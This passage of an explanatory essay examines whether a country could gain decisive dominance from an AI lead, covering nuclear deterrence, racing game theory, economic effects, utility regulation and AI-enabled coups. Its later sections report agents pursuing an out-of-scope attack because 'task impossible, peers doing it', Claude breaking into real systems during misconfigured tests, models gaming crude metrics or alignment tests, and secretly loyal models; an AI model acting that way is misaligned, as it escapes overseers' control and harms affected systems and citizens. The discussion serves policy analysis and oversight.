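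The leader would also need sensors that cover whole oceans and weapons close enough to hit every target at about the same time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could move up to 20 kilometres, which puts it anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres if it can leave the road. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so the leader would have to listen for most submarines. An American attack submarine takes more than six years to build. Underwater drones would be quicker to build, but the leader would need a great many, and its rival would probably notice.

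The rival could also use decoys, build more launchers or make its submarines quieter. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks these countermeasures would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper also cites work suggesting that AGI could make some nuclear weapons harder to destroy.

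### Missile defence

A leader that couldn't find every missile might try to shoot down the rest. The United States installed its first long-range interceptor in Alaska in 2004 and its 44th in 2017. It designed the system to stop a few North Korean missiles, not a Russian or Chinese attack.

AI could help interceptors tell real warheads from decoys, but the leader would still have to build the interceptors, radars and satellites. A government in a hurry could work much faster than the United States did, though probably not fast enough to finish during a lead of six to nine months. Fearon's doubts apply here too. A rival could build more missiles, or use low-flying cruise missiles that the system can't stop. It might also attack before the leader finished its defences.

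### Cyberattacks on command systems

The leader could instead attack the computers and radio links that carry launch orders. This needs no new factories, so it could happen much sooner than the other methods. AI's hacking ability is also improving very quickly.

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The models had to take control of the company's research systems without login details or human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model typically needed about 15 hours and $168, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

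The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and, through a set-up error, given them more initial access than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the most difficult category.

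Nuclear command is a much harder target than Zero Energy. An attacker would have to get into systems that governments isolate from the internet and people watch closely. It would then have to block every route for a launch order at the same time, without a full rehearsal. A country with one working submarine can still retaliate, so controlling one important server would not be enough, as it may be when hackers try to cripple a company.

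Blocking orders might not prevent a launch. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have rarely had a very large impact, even in wars involving countries with excellent hackers. That record predates the latest AI models, so it is a weak guide to what they could do.

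### New weapons

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find a rival's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI, a research institute, considers this possible but uncertain, because nuclear arsenals might prove very resistant to such attacks.

Designing the drones could take less time than producing them. A country that makes 1 million suitable drones a year would have to double production about ten times to make a billion a year. That takes ten months if production doubles every month, but ten years if it doubles every year. The drones would also have to reach silos deep inside the rival's territory and submarines at sea. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a country could quickly turn better AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers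 of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed too slowly to supply them soon.

Superintelligence might instead invent something that nobody has thought of. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system, and quotes a comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies also helped the Spanish, so they didn't win through technology alone. The Aztecs also had no way to destroy Spain's cities in return.

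### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949, yet it didn't dominate the Soviet Union during that time.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. According to figures its government later released, it had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Crews needed more than two days to assemble an early bomb, and in 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry one.

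In 1949, a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But it didn't think the bombing alone would make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore threaten to retaliate even without nuclear weapons.

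American leaders tried to use their lead in atomic weapons to get an agreement. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) describes how the bomb immediately led to an attempt at international control through the United Nations, the Baruch Plan. A UN agency would have controlled all dangerous atomic activities, and no country could have vetoed punishments for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first, and was already trying to build its own.

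The nuclear monopoly didn't let the United States control Soviet behaviour either. In 1948, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but these ones couldn't carry atomic bombs. The United States flew supplies into the city until Stalin lifted the blockade. Fear of the bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the supply planes, but it didn't stop him from imposing the blockade or keeping control of Eastern Europe.

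The United States also overestimated its lead. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, using a design that its spies had stolen.

AGI could be more useful than the small stock of atomic bombs the United States had from 1945 to 1949, because it could help design better AI and better weapons. A developer could also copy it far more quickly than the United States could make plutonium. But in other respects, dominance would be harder to achieve now. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while a lead in AI may last less than a year, and the leader's main rivals already have hundreds or thousands of warheads.

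### Why a lead might provoke an attack

The Soviet Union responded to America's lead by stealing its secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might do the same in an AI race, or might attack. Successful spying would end the leader's advantage, but if security is too good for spying, the rival may see force as its only chance. Tighter security could also make an attack easier, because it would probably concentrate the leader's work in fewer places.

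The rival could start by hacking or bombing data centres and chip factories rather than using nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government might accept the risk of a wider war if the alternative were permanent insecurity. They cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly attacked the leader. This is weak evidence, since the players faced no real danger, but it shows that people quickly think of attacking.

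Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They say the leader could then race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals don't understand how important superintelligence is, in which case the leader has little reason to race them.
- It hides its progress, which would be difficult when the work needs so many chips and so much electricity.
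- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning, which means the race is too close for the leader to slow down for safety.

If the leader needed years to build enough factories and drones for military dominance, its rivals would have warning and time to steal its technology or attack. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a decisive advantage is likely only if AI improves very suddenly.

A government that expected sudden AI progress to change the military balance might attack first on incomplete information. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that the nuclear powers spent a long time developing ideas about deterrence, talking to each other and building confidence. AI, however, could change the military balance within weeks or months.

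Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI programme. Politicians might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and bombing a nuclear power over something that looks harmless would be extremely risky. Bessent's warnings suggest that politicians in Washington take superintelligence more seriously than they used to. The risk of nuclear war is a much better reason to expect restraint. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk if it saw the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they also worry that competition over AI could turn a crisis there into a war.

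### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace, an idea they called mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to disable any project trying to build superintelligence. It would begin with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Governments that expected their projects to be wrecked would have no reason to start them.

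Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves more study, but they doubt it could work for long. Attacks on data centres wouldn't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. Developers might eventually need much less hardware, or be able to spread training across many sites, which would leave no obvious target.

Better security could also make MAIM more dangerous. If AI fixed most of the flaws in a project's software, hackers might not be able to stop the project, leaving missiles as the only threat to it. Competition under MAIM might also encourage governments to train AI to seek power over their rivals, which could make the AI harder to control.

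Another weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a government knows when a nuclear bomb has destroyed one of its cities, but may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, wasn't sure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less, and might recommend bombing a data centre that was doing something harmless.

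IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because it has no other way to compete. An agreement between the United States and China wouldn't remove the danger of Russian sabotage.

### A game between two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND use game theory to work out when countries would race. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Neither knows what the other will choose, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first.

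The winner receives A, and the loser receives B, its gains from using the winner's technology. If either country speeds up, both lose c, which represents dangers such as war or uncontrolled AI. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up wins with probability x, which is less than half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning.

| | Rival keeps to normal pace | Rival speeds up |
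| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep to normal pace | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Speed up | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival keeps to the normal pace, speeding up raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so it pays to speed up if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival speeds up, the country suffers the harm c whether or not it speeds up too. Speeding up is then always the better choice, because it improves the country's chance of winning without adding to the harm.

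Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so the left-hand side is 1.6. If c is 1, both countries speed up and expect 5 each, although they would expect 6 each if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If c is 3, neither wants to speed up unless it expects the other to. They can then both hold back and expect 6 each, but if they suspect each other, they could still both speed up and expect only 3 each.

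If the winner sells AGI as a utility, A and B are close together and there is little reason to race. If the winner can dominate the loser, the gap between A and B is enormous. Raising A from 10 to 100 in the example increases the left-hand side from 1.6 to 19.6. Governments that believe winning would bring dominance could therefore start a dangerous race even if they are wrong.

The result depends on the assumption that a second country speeding up adds no danger. If the added danger were more than 1.6 in the first example, a country would do better to keep to the normal pace even when its rival sped up. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change.

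They also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until one reaches AGI. Restraint is easier when AGI seems far away, because the countries have more time to benefit from cooperation and punish cheating. But a country can't punish cheating it doesn't detect, so each needs a reliable way to check on the other.

Katzke and Futerman think that the military advantage from AI and the harm from losing control of it rise together, because AI strong enough to defeat a nuclear power would be catastrophic if it escaped control. In their illustration, two countries that hold back each get a payoff of 10, and two that race each get 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But someone who expected to control the AI and dominate the world would give the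 lone racer a payoff far above 2, and could conclude that racing is better.

### The case against racing, and the reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that favour racing. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They then cut the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because competition would make war and other disasters more likely and leave less time for safety research and new laws.

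They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt it would bring dominance. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29, and theft or sabotage could keep the gap small.

With the new payoffs, a country no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back. But it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races, so racing is still slightly better on these numbers alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the rival more likely to race. By their figures, holding back is better if racing makes the rival more than 1.5 times as likely to race. For example, if racing raised the probability that the rival races from 40% to 80%, racing would be worth 1.4 on average and holding back 1.8. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, but their argument does depend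 on one country's choice having a fairly large effect on the other's.

Their October 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall argues more directly that the United States could lose a race, provoke a war or lose control of AI, and that China doesn't yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which they take as evidence that it isn't fully committed to a race either. November's rule on rented chips is evidence against this.

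Rendall and colleagues want governments to cooperate on safety, or at least to share what they learn. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its weapons or its superintelligence.

People who expect dominance can reply that one country's restraint is useless if another races in secret. They can also object that sceptics judge the safety of nuclear arsenals only against attacks that humans can imagine. Rendall and colleagues admit that predicting whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to predict how humans could defeat them.

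This is a good reason not to rule out dominance, but the leading country would face the same uncertainty. If a president's AI claimed it could destroy every enemy submarine at once, the president couldn't fully test the claim in advance, and the country could lose several cities if the claim was wrong. The president would also have to trust that the AI wasn't lying.

The leader might still gain a lot by threatening to attack, since a rival that doubted its weapons would survive might make concessions. But the rival might also put its missiles on higher alert and be quicker to launch them in a crisis.

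## What winning would do to rival firms, other countries and the public

Even if nuclear weapons prevent any country from dominating its rivals, the outcome of the race will matter a great deal to software companies, countries without a leading AI developer and people who live on their wages. Most of them would be better off if AI were sold as a metered utility than if one winner dominated, but some could lose badly either way.

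### Rival labs and software companies

If several labs sell similar models, only those that can fund each new model from thin margins or, like Google, from profits in another business will survive. A lab that falls a few months behind loses customers but can win them back with its next release. If one lab had a decisive lead, its rivals would have no such chance, and investors would have little reason to fund their attempts.

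Software companies face a different danger in a metered market, because everyone can rent the same intelligence. A company that has sold accounting software for 20 years can use Claude to improve it, but two graduates can use Claude to write a competing product. The older company's best protection is whatever a competitor can't rent, such as its customers' records or its reputation with auditors.

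In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, with plug-ins for fields such as sales and finance. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the release set off a trillion-dollar selloff in software shares, as investors speculated that it could make subscription software obsolete.

Share prices can fall this far before a company loses any revenue. If investors expect a company to earn $1 billion a year forever and want a 10% annual return, they will value it at $10 billion. If they come to believe that the profits will stop after ten years, they will value it at only about $6.1 billion, even though no customer has left. The selloff is therefore evidence of what investors feared, but they knew very little about how companies would use a product that had just come out.

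A leader that builds its own products can hurt software companies even if it still sells them access to its model. In the earlier example of a model that reads contracts, the developer charged 50 cents for work that cost it 10 cents. A software company that rents the model has to charge its own customers more than 50 cents, while the developer could sell the same service for 40 cents and still make a good profit. The software company can rent a model more cheaply elsewhere if other labs have equally good ones, but it has no comparable alternative if only the developer does.

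Competition between labs protects software companies from the labs, even though it also helps new software companies. If one lab dominated, the safest businesses would be those that own something the lab needs and can't quickly build, such as a drug factory or a hospital.

### Countries without a leading lab

Few governments could afford to compete at the frontier. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. If AI were sold as a utility, most countries wouldn't need to compete. A hospital in Brazil could rent the same model as one in Boston, without Brazil having to pay to train it.

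The drawback is dependence on foreign suppliers. A country that lost access to frontier models today would suffer only limited harm, because few hospitals or power grids need them to operate, but the harm will grow as more come to rely on them. The June order against Anthropic showed that a supplier's government can cut off every foreign customer at once. Open-weight models reduce this risk, but a country still needs the chips to run them.

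Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow whom Tom Reed quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects most countries without their own frontier models to "capture all the risk" from AI and few of the benefits. He thinks the countries that own the models will keep pulling ahead. One of them might then demand land or a military base from a customer country that lacks the economic leverage to refuse.

Some of these countries do have leverage now, because they supply the chips or the machines that make them. Forethought discusses a deal in which they would keep supplying the United States in return for access to frontier AI. The United States might break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed their help. One proposal is to give allies "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if they lost access. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to this, and a superintelligence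 might be able to disable the switches. A supplier would do better to ask for things it could keep, such as model weights and data centres on its own territory, while the United States still depended on it.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable countries with trusted institutions, such as South Korea, could certify AI systems and mediate between great powers that can't credibly check each other's AI. This role would give those countries influence for as long as both great powers wanted an agreement, but a winner that no longer feared its rival would have much less need for their help.

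Access to the best AI systems could shrink even if nobody gains a decisive lead. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government that expects AI to be decisive in war will want to keep its best systems away from third countries, which might leak them or pass on chips. A neutral country could therefore lose its supplier because Washington or Beijing wrongly believed that AI would bring a decisive advantage.

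CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes from August 2026, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) summarises its five routes from AGI to power:

- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information people see around the world
- new military capabilities
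- the risk of losing control of AI systems
- wider political consequences

Stokes argues that the first country to reach AGI wouldn't automatically become supreme, because it would still have to turn the technology into growth, influence or military strength. The fourth item on the list could even reduce the winner's power.

Stokes focuses on the possibility that China develops AGI first, although he says it hasn't formally made AGI a national goal. China's latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards it. He considers increasingly risky American responses, starting with diplomacy and moving on to faster development, espionage and cyber operations. But American intelligence might not know that China was about to succeed. The chips, data centres and staff that an AGI project needs all have ordinary civilian uses, so finding them doesn't prove that a secret project exists in the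 way that finding a uranium enrichment plant might.

That uncertainty would also make it hard for a smaller country to know which side to depend on. The report's recommendations cover other countries' sovereign choices about AI and ways to limit the disruption AGI would cause to society.

### Growth in one place

Amodei has a related worry about selling intelligence as a utility, the future his own company is trying to build. In his February interview with Patel, he said growth could reach 50% a year in and around Silicon Valley and barely change elsewhere.

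The San Francisco Bay Area produces roughly 4% of American output. Suppose its economy grew by 50% a year while the rest of the country grew by 2.5%.

| Year | Bay Area's share of US output | National growth over the following year | Output elsewhere, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 4.4% | 100% |
| 5 | 22% | 12.9% | 113% |
| 10 | 65% | 33.5% | 128% |

In the first year, national growth would be within the 4 to 5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, so the average would hide one region's much faster growth. People elsewhere would still get richer at about the usual rate. But after ten years, that region would produce nearly two-thirds of the country's output and pay a similar share of its taxes, which would give its companies enormous political influence.

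Such a gap would be hard to sustain if AI companies could sell freely, because growth could spread to wherever the workers and machines are. In Davidson's example, German factories build American-designed robots. A government trying to outgrow its rivals might ban such sales to protect its lead. That would stop growth from spreading this way and make the gap that worries Amodei more likely to last.

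### What a cheap utility would do to wages

Competition between AI companies is good for customers, but it doesn't protect the people whose work AI replaces. Suppose a paralegal who earns $40 an hour takes an hour to read and summarise a contract, and a model does the job equally well for 50 cents. A monopolist could charge $2 and still be far cheaper than the paralegal. The number of sellers affects whether the savings go to the law firm or the AI company, but the paralegal loses that work either way.

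The paralegal might still find other work, perhaps at better pay. If reading contracts costs almost nothing, companies may sign more of them and need more people to negotiate. Jones and Tonetti's weak links help workers here, because tasks that machines can't do become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. That helps an electrician more than someone who spent ten years learning a job that AI now does, and it won't help any workers if machines eventually do all the work.

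Employee pay and benefits already made up only 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year was similar, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 with a share below half.

Workers' share of income has been falling unevenly since about 1970, long before language models existed, so this figure doesn't measure the jobs AI has replaced. The share can also fall while pay rises. If total income grows by 5% and pay by 4%, a share of 50% drops to 49.5%.

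AI could also lower labour's share of gross domestic income without replacing any workers. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it wears out and ages, and AI chips lose their value within a few years. If a country builds a huge number of data centres, depreciation rises and pay becomes a smaller part of the total. High profits at chipmakers also lower the share. To show that AI was replacing workers, economists would need to find that pay and employment fell most in the jobs that use it most, after allowing for other causes.

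Whatever the cause, more of the income now goes to people who own assets. Angelo cites an estimate that the AI boom added $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025. Amodei has warned of personal fortunes in the trillions, and he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge is generous, but the founders would still decide who benefits. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu asks whose goals AI leaders mean when they talk about matching AI to human goals, because those leaders' interests differ from those of American workers and people in developing countries.

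### Regulating AI like a utility

Governments have long had special rules for businesses that people can't easily avoid. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois limit what grain warehouses charged, because a few firms handled nearly all the grain that passed through Chicago. Today, an electricity company usually has a duty to serve everyone in its area who pays, and a regulator controls its prices. In some places, the public owns the company.

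To set prices, an American regulator typically starts with the revenue that the company needs:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × capital)

Capital here is what the company has invested and not yet written off. Suppose a power company has $100 billion of equipment that lasts 40 years, running costs of $10 billion a year and an allowed return of 9%. In the first year, it can collect $21.5 billion: $10 billion for running costs, $2.5 billion for depreciation and $9 billion in returns. If an AI company had the same costs and allowed return but its equipment lasted only five years, depreciation would be $20 billion and it could collect $39 billion, more than half of it to replace old chips.

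Price control suits AI badly for other reasons too. A regulator can take most of a year to set a price, and the price of a fixed level of AI ability has recently fallen about sevenfold in that time. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a company whose permitted profit depends on its capital has a reason to buy too much capital. An AI company in that position would want even more data centres, which its customers would have to pay for, so price control could speed up the race.

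A duty to serve would be more useful against a leader that keeps its best model to build its own products, because the leader would have to sell the model to competing software companies on equal terms. But AI developers also refuse customers for good reasons, so the duty would need an exception for dangerous uses. A developer could abuse this exception to block a competitor unless someone independent decided what counted as dangerous.

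*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, is one of the more detailed proposals. It recommends regulating the AI industry with tools used for utilities and networks, including rules against favouring some customers and limits on owning several layers of the industry at once. A cloud provider might then have to choose between renting out computers and selling its own models on them. The paper also supports public alternatives to private suppliers.

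Small versions of a public alternative already exist. In 2025, two Swiss public universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus, and California passed a law to plan a public computing cluster. Neither project has a budget close to those of the leading American labs. A public model several months behind the most advanced ones could still serve schools and hospitals well and limit what private suppliers charge for ordinary work.

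Utility regulation also applies only within a country's borders. A Brazilian regulator could limit what an American company charges in Brazil, but it couldn't make the company keep selling there if the US government told it to stop. Public ownership of the best system would solve the problem of private monopoly, but it could give whoever runs the government a dangerous amount of power.

### When a country wins and its citizens lose

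Leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to carry out their orders. In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson pointed out that soldiers can refuse an illegal order and civil servants can delay one. A leader whose army and civil service consisted mostly of obedient AI wouldn't face this resistance.

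Suppose a president needs 20 officials to carry out an illegal plan, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about 1%. If 20 copies of the same AI held those jobs, they would probably all make the same decision, so the chance would be close to 80%. Real officials influence one another, so 1% is too low, but replacing many people who can each refuse with copies of one AI would still remove an important protection.

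*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three forms of this danger. A head of state or the head of an AI project could openly make AI workers loyal to one person. Someone could also give a model a secret loyalty during training. If that model helped to build later ones, including military systems, it might pass the loyalty on without anyone noticing. Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

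A metered market protects well against exclusive access, because the courts, the opposition and the press can rent AI about as good as the government's. It protects less well against the other two dangers. A government could buy an ordinary model and have it trained to obey the president, and a supplier could hide the same secret loyalty in every copy it sold to the ministries.

A decisive lead would make all of this worse. By definition, no one else could match the leader's AI, and a government afraid of losing the race would have a reason to put its best researchers into one secret project. Davidson told Gultasli that an intelligence explosion driven by software would be especially hard for the public to notice, because it needs no new data centres. A few hundred or a few thousand people might control the technology while most others had little idea what was happening.

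Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several safeguards. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors would check it for secret loyalties. Military AI would have to follow the law, and several institutions would share access to the most powerful systems. These measures would slow a government down, so one in a hurry might put them off until it had won. But they are much easier to introduce before AI has replaced the people whose cooperation a coup would need.

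Citizens of the winning country could lose their say over how they are governed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that even if the winner can overpower every foreign rival, it isn't clear that it could remain stable at home. Citizens might also have less bargaining power, because a government that gets its income from AI needs fewer taxpayers, and people whose work is no longer needed can't apply pressure by going on strike.

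Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in the autumn of 2026 that there was a reasonable chance of an AI disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people or overthrew the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that timescale an outlier, even among the people most worried about extreme risks.

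### Whether anyone would control the winning system

People who expect the first mover to dominate the world mostly assume that it will control its AI. Amadori and colleagues compare them with people who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction. Both groups expect AI to improve very quickly and become immensely powerful, but the second group doubts that anyone will know how to control it. If the second group is right, the winning country could be no better off than the losers.

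Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* offers some evidence of how well developers can rule this out today. It argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use unnoticed. It also argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that, if it existed, the company's safeguards were somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

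Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk in July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

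The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. The harsh findings suggest that Anthropic didn't use the veto to protect its reputation.

The main reason for reassurance in July was that AI systems had limited abilities. That can't apply to a system capable of winning the race decisively, such as one that could disarm a nuclear power or outgrow the world economy. Its developer would have to rely on training and safeguards, which METR trusted less. Those might improve before anyone builds such a system. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold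 for automated research by July.

Recent accidents also show how hard it is to monitor AI at this scale. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed a set of records that contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The cases suggest that a developer can take months to discover what its AI has done. They are weak evidence that Claude wanted to escape anyone's control, because it had been misinformed.

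Acemoglu thinks better training and monitoring can solve the problem. He blames developers for rewarding AI on crude measures, such as how many tasks it completes, which encourages it to cheat. In one case he cites, OpenAI's agents recognised that an attack was outside their task but went ahead, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". He wants developers to concentrate on narrower uses with carefully chosen measures of success. If he is right, control is possible, but a developer racing to build AI that can do everything is unlikely to take his advice.

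There is no agreed way to tell whether he is right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Developers publish alignment test results, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

Loss of control changes the incentive to race because the harm could outweigh the benefits of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes this possibility. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower uses the pause to catch up. According to the paper, this ends when the follower becomes more worried about a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply doesn't end it. If that is true outside the model, showing China evidence of how AI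 can escape control might help the United States more than another export rule.

### Whether a careful leader would be safer

The usual reply is that someone will build AGI anyway, so a careful developer should get there first. Amodei has long defended Anthropic this way. He thinks a company that builds AI carefully and succeeds commercially can make its competitors compete on safety. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company has also said that "you can't do safety from second place".

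The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but it ignores the effect of an extra competitor on everyone else. Suppose a careless winner has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI and a careful one has a 10% chance. A careful company joins the race and has a 30% chance of winning, which lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17%. If its presence also makes every developer hurry, and this adds five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 22%. In general, joining makes the world safer only if:

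(chance of winning) × (careless risk − careful risk) > (risk added by extra competition)

These numbers are invented, and the last term is the hardest to estimate. A company already in the race faces a different choice, because its competitors may not slow down if it leaves. Anthropic's case for staying in 2026 could therefore be stronger than its case for joining in 2021.

The evidence on Anthropic's caution is mixed. The company delayed Mythos, strictly limits biology questions and refuses to sell to Chinese-owned firms, all of which cost it money. But Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms reproduced by thezvi, says it dropped its safety policy's promise to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also reports that METR found the company moving about twice as fast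 as before in the same autumn that Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. Even if Amodei is sincere, he has to answer to investors who expect the company to keep winning.

Outside inspectors could help the public judge whether a leader is as careful as it says. Anthropic has promised six METR staff the same sort of access as employees. But Mother Jones points out that this access depends on company policy, so the inspectors are far less independent than bank examiners, whom a bank can't dismiss when it dislikes their findings. Until AI inspectors have similar legal powers, the public will have to trust a leader most when that leader has the most to gain from pressing on.
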